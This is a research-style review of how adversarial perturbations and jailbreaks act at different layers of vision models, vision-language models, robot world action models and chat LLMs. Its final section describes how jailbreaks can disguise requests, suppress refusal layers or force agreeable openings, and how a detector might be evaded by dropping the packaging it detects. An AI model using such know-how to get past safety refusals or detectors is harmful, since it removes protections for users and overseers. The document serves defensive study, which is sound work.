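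*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason why the norm (length) of the residual stream grows with depth. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average, so the norm after $L$ layers is about $\sqrt{L}$. In real models, the norm can grow faster. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. The square-root rule would give 2.9.

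How much the norm grows varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analysed. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the norm grew 3.1 times in GPT-J and 8.8 times in a Llama model over five sampled layers. At the same layer, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama, so a raw strength copied from one model to another could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Heimersheim and Turner even saw the norm fall in parts of some EleutherAI models.

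The norm matters because of normalisation. In models such as Llama, each layer rescales the stream to a standard length before using it. Apart from a learned scale for each coordinate, a layer receives

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $x$ is the stream and $d$ its number of dimensions. Only the direction of $x$ survives. If a perturbation $p$ is at right angles to $x$, it turns that direction by an angle $\varphi$ with $\tan\varphi = \lVert p\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$. Take a perturbation of norm 5. Added to an activation of norm 10, it is 50% of the activation's size and turns it by 27 degrees. Added to one of norm 100, it is 5% and turns it by 3 degrees. An experimenter who used norm 5 at both depths would find the early layer far more fragile, having pushed it ten times as hard.

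The early perturbation also shrinks relative to the stream as the stream grows. If no layer changed its output in response, the perturbation too would be only 5% of the stream by the time the norm reached 100. Any extra effect must come from the layers in between, which received the perturbation while it was still large relative to the stream.

### Absolute, relative and equal-damage matching

Absolute matching uses the same perturbation norm at every layer. In most models, this makes early attacks look more harmful than later ones, and early noise defences look more disruptive to attacks.

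Relative matching divides by the typical norm at each layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength of an added vector $p$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert p \rVert}{r_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \text{mean norm of the unmodified stream at layer } \ell .$$

Raj added steering vectors at seven depths in four language models, always with $\eta = 0.20$, and measured how much a vector for one behaviour changed another behaviour. The average effect was about 0.036 near 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. A difference in norms can't explain that peak. Raj tested steering vectors and not attacks, so the peak isn't direct evidence of adversarial vulnerability.

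A single mean norm per layer is usually good enough. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that last-token norms in Llama-3.1-8B varied by only 2–8% of their mean from layer 3 onwards, and by 7–13% before that. The first position in a prompt needs separate treatment because its norm can be disproportionately large in Llama and Qwen models, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows. The norms also have to come from the same copy of the model as the experiment, because the number format affects them. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a norm of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models.

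Relative matching can make layers with large outliers look more sensitive than they are. A few outlier dimensions, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes in the residual stream, can account for much of the norm. If later layers make little use of these dimensions, the norm overstates the useful signal, and a perturbation of 10% of the norm may be a very large disturbance to the other dimensions. Relative matching also doesn't apply directly to every intervention. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of each activation's norm for methods that add a vector, but notes that methods that rotate or interpolate activations have no directly comparable setting.

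The third option is to adjust the strength at each layer until the model's normal behaviour suffers equally. This works for noise, filters, rotations and retraining alike. The damage can be a loss of accuracy, or a change in the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation that shows what the second kind of matching does. Let $v$ be the direction of the perturbation, $c$ its strength, $s$ the score one is trying to change, and $F$ the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction. For small perturbations the divergence $\kappa$ and the change in score are

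$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s = \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}} .$$

With $\kappa$ fixed, the remaining quantity is the ratio of the direction's effect on the score to its effect on outputs in general. Luo and colleagues used this ratio to compare directions within one layer, but it is just as useful for comparing layers. If the stream at one layer were ten times as long with everything else unchanged, the numerator and denominator would both shrink tenfold and the ratio would stay the same, so there is no need to measure norms.

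The numbers in this table are invented, for an early layer with activations of norm 10 and a late one with norm 100.

| Matching | Noise at the early layer | Noise at the late layer | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute (norm 5) | 5 | 5 | Early layers, which receive a larger relative dose |
| Relative (10%) | 1 | 10 | Layers whose norm comes largely from unused or outlier dimensions |
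| Equal damage (2 points of accuracy) | 2 | 15 | Layers where the chosen benchmark misses the damage |

Equal-damage matching is the most useful of the three methods for deciding where to put a defence, because the defender has to accept the damage. But it is a poor way to find the most fragile layer. If any disturbance to layer 1 ruins the model, equal-damage matching will shrink the disturbance there until the fragility no longer shows in the results. Relative matching is better for that. The evidence that a layer matters most is much stronger if it ranks first under both methods than under only one.

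### Measuring the cost

Comparing layers at equal damage is fair only if the damage is measured well. Raj measured it as lost accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, science questions and common sense, and set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A steering strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. Raj then froze the layer and strength and tested both the steering and the benchmarks again on new questions.

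| Budget | Settings tested | Settings that still passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The steering effect held up well, and most of the failures with a budget of 1 point came from the benchmarks. Raj warns that some of these may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage. More worryingly, with a budget of 3 points, accuracy on GSM8K, an unprotected benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, although most of the individual drops were too uncertain to establish separately. Steering at two different layers could therefore reduce accuracy on the protected benchmarks by the same 3 points but reduce accuracy on arithmetic by very different amounts.

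Raj chose each layer by its effect on behaviour and considered the damage only afterwards. The first scan multiplied the same coefficient by the typical length of the steering vectors at each layer, so it held neither the absolute nor the relative strength constant. The chosen layers, where steering had the most effect in that search, were 11 to 16 (counting from 0) in three 32-layer models and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. This method would have passed over a nearby layer with a slightly smaller effect and half the damage. A fairer comparison would vary the strength at every layer and plot the damage at each level of protection.

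For jailbreaks, the cost should include refusals of harmless requests and incoherent answers.

### Random directions, parameter counts and lucky layers

An adversarial perturbation might change the answer more often at layer 5 than at layer 20, even at equal relative strength. This could mean that layer 5 is especially vulnerable to attack, or that the model is sensitive to any disturbance there. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same size at the same layer. In Raj's 109 frozen settings, the learned vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal norm shifted it by almost nothing.

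Random directions are an easy control to pass, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between random vectors and the steering vector that Luo and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of only 0.014. They therefore added two harder controls and matched all the vectors by KL divergence. For the first, they drew random directions from the eight along which activations varied most. For the second, they rebuilt the steering vector from the same pairs of examples but flipped the sign of each pair at random.

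The real vector changed the score by 4.23. The top 5% of purely random vectors exceeded 2.35, the top 5% from the eight main directions exceeded 3.84, and the top 5% of sign-flipped vectors exceeded 4.12. Four of the 320 sign-flipped vectors changed the score more than the real one did, but all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it (cosine similarity above 0.80). The sign-flipped control can therefore be too strict, because it can include near copies of the vector being tested.

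Other meaningful directions can also have as large an effect as the intended one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a normalised effect of 0.54 for a steering vector in a Qwen model, 0.18 for a random vector of the same norm, and 0.67 for a steering vector for a different task. The random control alone would have made the first vector look special. For adversarial perturbations, a comparable control would be the change in activations that an attack on another input produces, rescaled to the same size.

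Retraining experiments need a control for the number of parameters. In convolutional networks, where the early-layer claim began, later layers are usually much wider. A 3×3 convolution with 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights, and one with 512 channels has 2,359,296, or 64 times as many. If retraining the late layers helps more, the extra weights may be the reason. A larger gain from retraining the early layers is more convincing because it comes from fewer weights.

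Transformer layers are normally all the same size, so groups with equal numbers of layers can be compared fairly, but including the embeddings in one group can make it much larger. The 12-layer BERT has about 23 million parameters in its token embeddings and 7 million in each layer, so "the embeddings and the first three layers" has more than twice as many parameters as "the last three layers". A researcher can leave the embeddings out, or retrain only a random subset of the larger group's weights, equal in number to the smaller group's.

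Testing many layers also makes it likely that one will look good by chance. Suppose a defence reduces the attack success rate to exactly 50% whichever of a model's 32 layers it is applied to. With a separate sample of 100 prompts for each layer, the standard error is 5 points, and the lowest measured rate will be about 40% on average. That layer's apparent advantage should vanish on new prompts. To avoid this problem, researchers can choose the layer on one set of examples and report its performance on another, as Raj did for steering.

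### Adaptive attacks and obstructed gradients

Tests of a defence must also include an attacker who knows about it. The simplest such test runs PGD through the defended model, but PGD can fail even when the model isn't robust. Suppose a filter rounds every activation to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push an activation over a rounding threshold and alter the answer, so adversarial inputs still exist, but the gradient no longer leads PGD to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can also happen when a defence makes gradients noisy or misleading.

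Gradient masking can distort a comparison between layers because the same filter may obstruct the gradient more at one depth than at another. The layer with the highest robust accuracy would then be the one where PGD works worst.

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, bases a defence on the observation that an attack on a network's final answer leaves the predictions from most intermediate layers intact. The defence gives a convolutional network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, and attaches a classifier to many of its layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class. This prevents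 any single layer from dominating, so an attacker should have to fool several at once.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) against AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They got the 72% by testing a combination of three defended models on 128 test images.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and attacked it again. They used a single model, so its AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 starts below 72%. From the second PGD row onwards, each row except the last adds something to the attack above it.

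| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

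The evaluation used 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far larger than that. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while optimising the attack and restoring it for the test. An attack optimised on the real model should normally work better than one optimised on a slightly different model. When it works worse, the real model's gradients are probably the cause.

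Two checks that took less compute had supported the same conclusion. A plot of the loss around an image had many sharp spikes, but it became much smoother without the randomness. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the near-zero accuracy reported in the first version of the re-evaluation to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so perturbations could reach 160/255. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses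 all 54 layers, and argues that some successful attacks had changed what people see in the image. The defence may therefore be somewhat more robust than the table suggests, but not enough to support the AutoAttack score.

This history was fairly typical of defences that combine several predictions. Philippon and Gagné (2023) had already written in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most of them remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The history also weakens the evidence that a layer's robustness depends on its depth. Showing that a layer is robust requires an attack aimed at that layer. The intermediate layers had seemed robust because the original attacks targeted only the final answer, and they gave much less protection once the attack targeted the layers' average.

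The attacker should therefore use the same effort and workarounds on every layer, including attacks borrowed from the undefended model. Each layer's score should be its result against the attack that works best on it. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the attacked inputs to disk and checking them with a separate program that is given only the original images and the defence, which would have caught the 160/255 perturbations before publication.

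## Following a perturbation from the first layer to the last

A researcher can compare the clean and attacked runs layer by layer to see where they diverge, or restore some clean activations in the attacked run to see which differences matter. In image models, the layers identified by these two methods can be at opposite ends of the network.

### Comparing the two runs

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) compared 500 pairs of clean and attacked images in ViT-B, a 12-layer Vision Transformer. Their attack altered each image slightly until its final classification vector nearly matched that of an unrelated target image. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

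The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. In layers 0 to 2, the classification vector hardly differed between the two runs. It diverged gradually in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, its similarity to the original fell sharply and its similarity to the target image rose. The vectors at the patch positions followed a similar course, and 80–100% of them had a similarity above 0.8 in layers 0 to 2.

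Individual neurons showed the same pattern. Islam and colleagues scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient, listed the highest-scoring neurons for the clean image and for the attacked one, and called a neuron adversarial if it appeared only on the attacked image's list. When the lists held the top 2% of neurons, few were adversarial in the early layers, but the share peaked at 60–70% in the late layers before dropping in the last layer or two.

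The set-up would produce part of this curve in any model. The classification vector starts identical in both runs and changes only through attention to the patches. The attack stops only when the final vector is close to the target's, so the runs had to diverge somewhere. The more informative result is that the runs stayed close for so long, even in their patch vectors, which differ from the start.

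### Reading a label from every layer

Cosine similarity can show that two activations differ, but not whether the difference changes the label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for label changes in *Ensemble everything everywhere* by attaching a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of ResNet152, a convolutional network. When they attacked the network's final answer on 128 small images, with a perturbation size of 8/255, only the probes in the very last layers lost much accuracy, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only there.

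Like the early-layer attacks, attacks on middle and late layers mainly fooled probes at nearby depths. In tests on 512 images, each attack targeted a single probe and reduced its accuracy to zero. The layers fell into roughly three groups, early, middle and late, and an attack on a layer in one group usually didn't fool the other two groups. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this adversarial layer de-correlation.

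An attack can fool a probe at layer 10 without fooling one at layer 43. Everything layer 43 receives comes through layer 10, so if the later probe still gives the right class, that class was recoverable from layer 10, even though the probe there got every image wrong. An attack on the final answer also passes through layer 10, but it leaves the probe's output there almost unchanged, so a stable output is no evidence that the perturbation is absent or harmless.

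These layer-by-layer results cover only ResNet152. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also put probes on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but used them to test the combined prediction. With the CrossMax rule, some robust accuracy remained at 5/255, while the last layer alone and the average of the probes both lost theirs at around 3/255. This hints at de-correlation in a transformer but doesn't show the three groups. The re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues also showed that the layers fail separately only when the attacker targets one of them.

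*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the experiment needed for transformers. For each block, it optimises an image to turn the block's features as far as possible from their clean direction, then follows that image through all the vision and language layers. However, it tracks how the representation aligns with the main directions of the model's weights rather than which label a probe would predict from it.

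In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, probes for simple concepts behave much like the ResNet152 probes. The version tested has a vision transformer as its image encoder, with layer 11 as the last layer. An attack that changed a CLIP-based classifier's label from lemon to tomato raised the output of a "sphere" probe at layer 11 and lowered that of an "ovaloid" probe. At layers 0 and 6, the "sphere" probe's output stayed the same throughout the attack. When the attack turned a lemon into a banana, the "yellow" probe's output stayed the same at every layer, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

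This evidence comes from only a few example images. The "sphere" probes also worked better in later layers even on clean images, and a probe that detects a concept poorly at layer 0 can't show whether an attack changed it there. Colour would be a better test because the "red" and "yellow" probes were about equally accurate at all depths. If an attack from lemon to tomato didn't change the "red" probe's output until layer 11, the evidence for a late change would be much more convincing.

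The depth at which the right label appears also depends on training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, were more likely than the original model to reach the correct class at an earlier layer. However, these corruptions were not optimised against the model, and the improvement didn't carry over to other families of corruption.

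### Restoring clean activations

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) defines causal tracing as restoring selected clean activations in a run on a corrupted input and measuring how much of the original behaviour returns. The restoration has to be partial because restoring the whole state at any layer would reproduce the clean output.

One way to restore less is to mix the two states. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) does this in models that judge inputs as safe or unsafe, at one layer at a time and with strengths $\epsilon$ of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If $h_k$ is the state after layer $k$, the mixed state is

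$$\tilde h_k = (1-\epsilon)\,h_k^{\text{attacked}} + \epsilon\,h_k^{\text{clean}} .$$

Mixing doesn't escape the problem entirely. Let $F_k$ be the function that the layers after $k$ compute. If $F_k$ were linear, then the output would be

$$F_k(\tilde h_k) = (1-\epsilon)\,F_k(h_k^{\text{attacked}}) + \epsilon\,F_k(h_k^{\text{clean}}),$$

which is the same mixture of the attacked and clean outputs whatever $k$ is. Restoring 40% of the state would remove 40% of the attack's effect on the output at layer 1 and at layer 30. When the whole state is mixed, then, any difference between depths comes from the non-linearity of the layers above.

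The other way is to restore the state fully but only at some positions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. It runs the model on an image with two objects and on a second image with one of them missing, then copies either the activations at an object's position or the classification vector from one run to the other. The title refers to the difference between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses.

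When only some positions are restored, the two ends of the curve are known in advance. Restoring the classification vector has no effect before the first layer, where it is the same in both runs, and recovers everything after the last layer, where it is the classifier's only input. Restoring the image patches recovers everything before the first layer and nothing after the last. In any successful attack on such a model, the curve will therefore rise for the classification vector and fall for the patches, so only the depth at which this happens is informative.

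### Neutralising neurons in a vision transformer

Islam and colleagues then tested where an intervention helps. Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, uses a set of clean and attacked images to identify neurons as adversarial. It multiplies those neurons' activations by a fixed coefficient, 0.1 in the main experiments, and leaves the others unchanged. Because it doesn't insert clean activations into the attacked run, it isn't guaranteed to restore the correct answer at any layer.

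They applied the defence to growing groups of layers in ViT-B. When they started from the input, neutralising layer 0 alone gave high accuracy on attacked images, and adding more layers changed little. When they started from the output, accuracy was still near zero after they had neutralised eight of the twelve layers (4 to 11), and it improved substantially only when they added layer 3.

The defence probably fails in the late layers because the attack's effect has by then spread over so many neurons that scaling down the listed ones no longer removes it. Many more neurons count as adversarial in these layers, so the defence suppresses more of them and could be damaging the model. That explanation is less likely, because accuracy stayed high when Islam and colleagues neutralised the late layers as well as layer 0.

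Because the layers were tested in growing groups, layer 0 is the only early layer tested by itself. Layer 1, 2 or 3 alone might work as well, or better.

The choice of neurons may also explain less of the success at layer 0 than it appears to. Across all layers, neutralisation raised ViT-B's accuracy from 0% to 71.6% against the attack that matches a target image, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while accuracy on clean images fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input without targeting adversarial neurons, reached 45.8% against the same attack, so a large part of the recovery needs only some disturbance near the input. That attack runs for up to 2,000 steps and fits its perturbation closely to one model. Against a cruder, single-step attack, neutralisation helped little, raising ViT-B's accuracy from 68.0% to 72.3% and leaving that of two other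 models unchanged.

We would expect this pattern if early changes work partly by upsetting a finely tuned perturbation. Scaling random neurons in layer 0 by 0.1 would show how much the selection of neurons adds, and optimising an attack through the neutralised model would show how much of the protection remains. Islam and colleagues report neither experiment, though they mention gradient masking as a possible reason for the weak results against the single-step attack. They provide good evidence that this attack is easier to disrupt at layer 0 than in the late layers, but much weaker evidence that a defence at layer 0 would hold.

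### How much mixing an attack survives

A finely tuned perturbation should be easy to disrupt. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) measured how easy this is at different depths, using images optimised to jailbreak LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which feeds an image into a 32-layer language model. They took the features of a successful attack at one layer, mixed in those of a natural image, and recorded whether the attack still worked. They mixed by percentage because activation norms differ between layers. Text jailbreaks in language models raise separate questions about depth.

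At layer 31, the attack still worked when 40% natural features were mixed in. At layer 11, it failed unless more than 90% of the adversarial features were kept. Mixing in 30% natural features there raised the loss on the attacker's intended reply above 1.2, although a loss of 0.28 was enough for the attack to fail. Lin and colleagues conclude that the attack depends more on model-specific features in shallower layers, and that this is why such images rarely work on other models. They saw the same dependence in other architectures.

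The tolerance at layer 31 is not very surprising, because little of the network is left above it. Suppose the attacked state gives the word "Sure" a lead of 10 over its nearest rival, and the natural image's state gives the rival a lead of 5. If the remaining computation were linear, a mixture with 40% natural features would still give "Sure" a lead of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 4$. Almost any successful attack would tolerate mixing at layer 31. At layer 11, the mixture has to pass through another 21 layers, and a state halfway between two images may be unlike any that occurred in training. The narrow region at layer 11 is therefore better evidence about the attack than the wide region at layer 31, but the model itself may cause part of the narrowness. *FORCE* also mixes two successful attacks with each other in its appendix, which is a useful check because neither end of that mixture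 is a natural image.

The idea that early features are the model-specific ones is also open to dispute. Lin and colleagues steered the attack towards wider regions in the first half of the layers and reduced its reliance on fine-grained image detail. The modified attack worked more often on other models, and on one benchmark its success rate against a newer LLaVA model rose from 61% to 69%. That comparison combined the two changes, so the gain can't be attributed to the early layers alone. For image-and-text encoders, *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports that skipping a later layer changed the output more than skipping an earlier one, but that attacks concentrating on the later layers can overfit to the model they were made on. An attack could well be model-specific in both the early and late layers, for different reasons.

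### SteerTrace and the late layers

The most detailed tracing so far is in robotics. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked eight world action models, which predict both the next few video frames and the robot's next movements. One part of the network handles the video and another handles the actions. At each layer, the action part receives information from the video part through attention, in vectors called keys and values.

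For each model they optimised one perturbation of at most 4/255, added it to every camera frame, and used it to push a chosen component of the movement towards a target value. On three of the models, the success rate on a set of simulated tasks fell from 94–100% to 0%. Because the attack has a target, its effect is a number $T$, the distance by which it moves the action towards that target. If restoring some clean activations reduces the effect to $T'$, the share removed is

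$$R = 1 - \frac{T'}{T} .$$

This is a finer measure than whether the right answer returns, since it can register a layer that carries a tenth of the attack.

Dai and colleagues restored only the keys and values that the action part receives, which left the video part's own stream under attack. They did this separately for the positions representing the current frame and the predicted future. They also traced a second version of the attack, optimised to keep the predicted video close to normal so that a person checking it might notice nothing. The table shows the share of the effect removed in FastWAM-Joint, a model whose last video layer is layer 29.

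| Clean keys and values restored | Standard attack | Attack that keeps the video near normal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted future, best single layer | 23% (layer 27) | at most 3% |
| Predicted future, layers 25–29 | 42% | 8% |
| Predicted future, all layers | 64% | 12% |
| Current frame, best single layer | 14% | 34% (layer 26) |
| Current frame, layers 25–29 | 34% | 82% |
| Current frame, all layers | 47% | 99% |

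Restoring any single layer from 0 to 9 removed less than 1.5% of the attack's effect. The second attack works through the current frame instead of the predicted future, but it also reaches the action mostly in the last five layers. In two other models, restoring the current frame in those layers removed 75% and 85% of the second attack's effect.

The first ten layers of the video part still matter, because the perturbation comes in with the camera image and passes through all of them. Restoring what the action part receives from layer 5 doesn't change the attacked video stream, which still carries the perturbation up to layer 26. If Dai and colleagues had restored the entire video stream after layer 5, the attack would have vanished. Their result shows where the perturbation crosses from video to action.

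They also examined the feed-forward neurons in layers 10 to 29 of the video part. They estimated each neuron's contribution as its change under attack times the gradient of $T$, chose the top 1,024 (0.36% of the total), and restored those to their clean values on new frames. This removed 72–96% of the effect in six of the models. Restoring the same number of random neurons removed at most 4%, and restoring the neurons whose activations had changed most also removed far less than restoring the chosen ones. The experiment leaves out layers 0 to 9, so it can't show whether early or late layers matter more.

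The same mismatch between size and effect appears in the residual stream. Across the models, the direction in which the attack changed the stream most accounted for 41–66% of the change, measured by squared length. Keeping only the change in that direction reproduced at most 7% of the effect on the action. The next fifteen directions accounted for only 11–18% of the change, but removing them cancelled 96–99% of the effect in seven models, compared with 13–39% for fifteen random directions. In the eighth model, removing them cancelled 73%.

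This is a serious problem for layer-by-layer comparison. Cosine similarity and distance mainly reflect the directions that change most, and in these models those directions had almost no effect on the action. Clean and attacked activations with a similarity of 0.95 could already differ in every way required for the attack to succeed, while activations with a similarity of 0.5 might differ mainly in ways that have little effect on later layers. World action models are an unusual kind of transformer, and the attack uses one perturbation for all inputs, so the proportions may be different in an image classifier. Even so, tests are needed to show whether the largest change is the important one.

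### Where a change enters and where it becomes decisive

In all these models, the perturbation enters with the image and is present from the first layer. A trained model without randomness always computes the same output from the same state, so every attacked state, including the one before layer 1, already leads to the wrong answer. Which layer counts as decisive therefore depends on the method used to read the state or the limited repair being tested.

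Measured with a linear probe, the decisive layers in ResNet152 are the last few. In ViT-B, Islam and colleagues used a repair that scales down the neurons that differ between the clean and attacked runs. This repair has almost stopped working by layer 4, although the classification vector doesn't turn sharply towards the target image until layer 9. Between those layers, the representations of the attacked and clean images are still similar by cosine similarity, so applying the repair where the two runs differ most would be too late.

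A stronger repair might still work at layer 9, since restoring the whole state certainly would. To find out how the difficulty changes with depth, a researcher could measure, at each layer separately, the smallest number of neurons that must be restored to their clean values to bring back the right label, choosing the neurons by their estimated effect, as in *SteerTrace*. If that number rises steadily from layer 0, the attack is easiest to undo in the early layers. If it falls again near the output, where the wrong label may depend on only a few directions, the attack is easier to undo in the early and late layers than in the middle.

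## At what depth jailbreaks take effect in language models

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request only if it internally represents the request as harmful and later layers turn that representation into a refusal. A jailbreak can interfere with either step. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests starting at layer 12, and the layers around 18 produce the refusal. Three jailbreaks could get the same harmful answer from this model in different ways. One disguises the request, so the probe fails. Another leaves the probe's result unchanged but weakens the effect of the layers around 18. With a third, the refusal forms as usual, but the prompt makes an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" so likely that the last few layers produce it anyway.

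Researchers have three depths to find: where a probe can detect harmful intent, where refusal is determined, and where a jailbreak changes the outcome. Probes can locate only the first of these. To find where refusal is determined, researchers have to intervene inside the model and count how often it refuses. To find where a jailbreak changes the outcome, they need successful attacks and a way to undo or interrupt their effect at a chosen depth. There is plenty of evidence about where intent can be detected, and much less about the other two depths.

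### Safety layers and early detection

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared activations at each layer for pairs of two harmless prompts and pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. The two kinds of pair looked similar in the first layers and then diverged. To find where the responsible layers begin and end, they scaled the weights of groups of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. They concluded that a short run of consecutive layers around the middle of the model is crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones, and called these the safety layers. Because the scaling test counts refusals, it is evidence about where refusal is determined, but it doesn't show where a jailbreak would interfere.

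The 2024 paper on layer-specific editing reported that normal and harmful prompts diverged only from layer 11, but that several layers critical to safety were among the early ones. These findings are compatible because an early layer can be essential to refusal if later layers use its output to recognise the request, even when a probe on the early layer can't yet detect that the request is harmful.

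*EEG-Defender* (2024) builds on the observation that jailbreak prompts resemble plain harmful prompts in the early and middle layers. It checks prompts at those depths and stops the model from answering if they look harmful. If the resemblance reflects harmful intent, these jailbreaks don't hide that intent from the model and must take effect in later layers. But most jailbreak prompts contain the harmful request, so some of the resemblance in the early layers may come from shared words.

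Later researchers haven't agreed on a depth either. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) list some studies that emphasise the lower layers, others that emphasise the lower and middle layers, and others that emphasise the deeper layers.

### Jailbreak detection at every layer

Mia and colleagues looked for signs of jailbreaks in all 32 layers of three chat models: Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, they trained a nonlinear classifier on the activation at the prompt's last token. Their data for this analysis included 52,000 benign prompts, 32,490 plain harmful ones and 9,830 jailbreaks of nine kinds. The table shows how accurately the classifiers detected plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Layers are numbered from 0.

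| Layer | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 12 | 95.5% | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 88.5% | 98.5% |

This curve is plausible for harmful intent, which becomes readable gradually over the first half of the model. It also fits the objection that layers near the embeddings contain little information about a request's overall meaning.

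For eight of the nine kinds of jailbreak, by contrast, detection accuracy was at least 99.5% at every layer of every model, including layer 0. For the ninth, a mixed set called Jailbroken, it started at about 87% and peaked at 99.3% in Llama-2. Mia and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are visible throughout the network, so a detector doesn't depend on one layer.

The classifier at layer 0 misses about half of plain harmful requests, so it probably detects jailbreaks by how they are written rather than by recognising harm. Some of the nine kinds of jailbreak wrap the request in a long story, some encode it as a cipher, and others add a string of odd tokens. One round of attention is enough to pass traces of these features to the last position. One could test this explanation by putting harmless requests into the same stories, ciphers and strings. If the classifier flags those too, it has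 learned to detect the format rather than the harm. The layer-by-layer tables do not include a separate false alarm rate for benign prompts.

Detecting a jailbreak's packaging can still be a good defence. When a classifier at one chosen layer blocked the prompts it flagged, attack success on Llama-2 fell to 0% for eight kinds of jailbreak and 0.74% for the ninth. However, Mia and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knows about the classifier could try to write a jailbreak without the packaging it detects.

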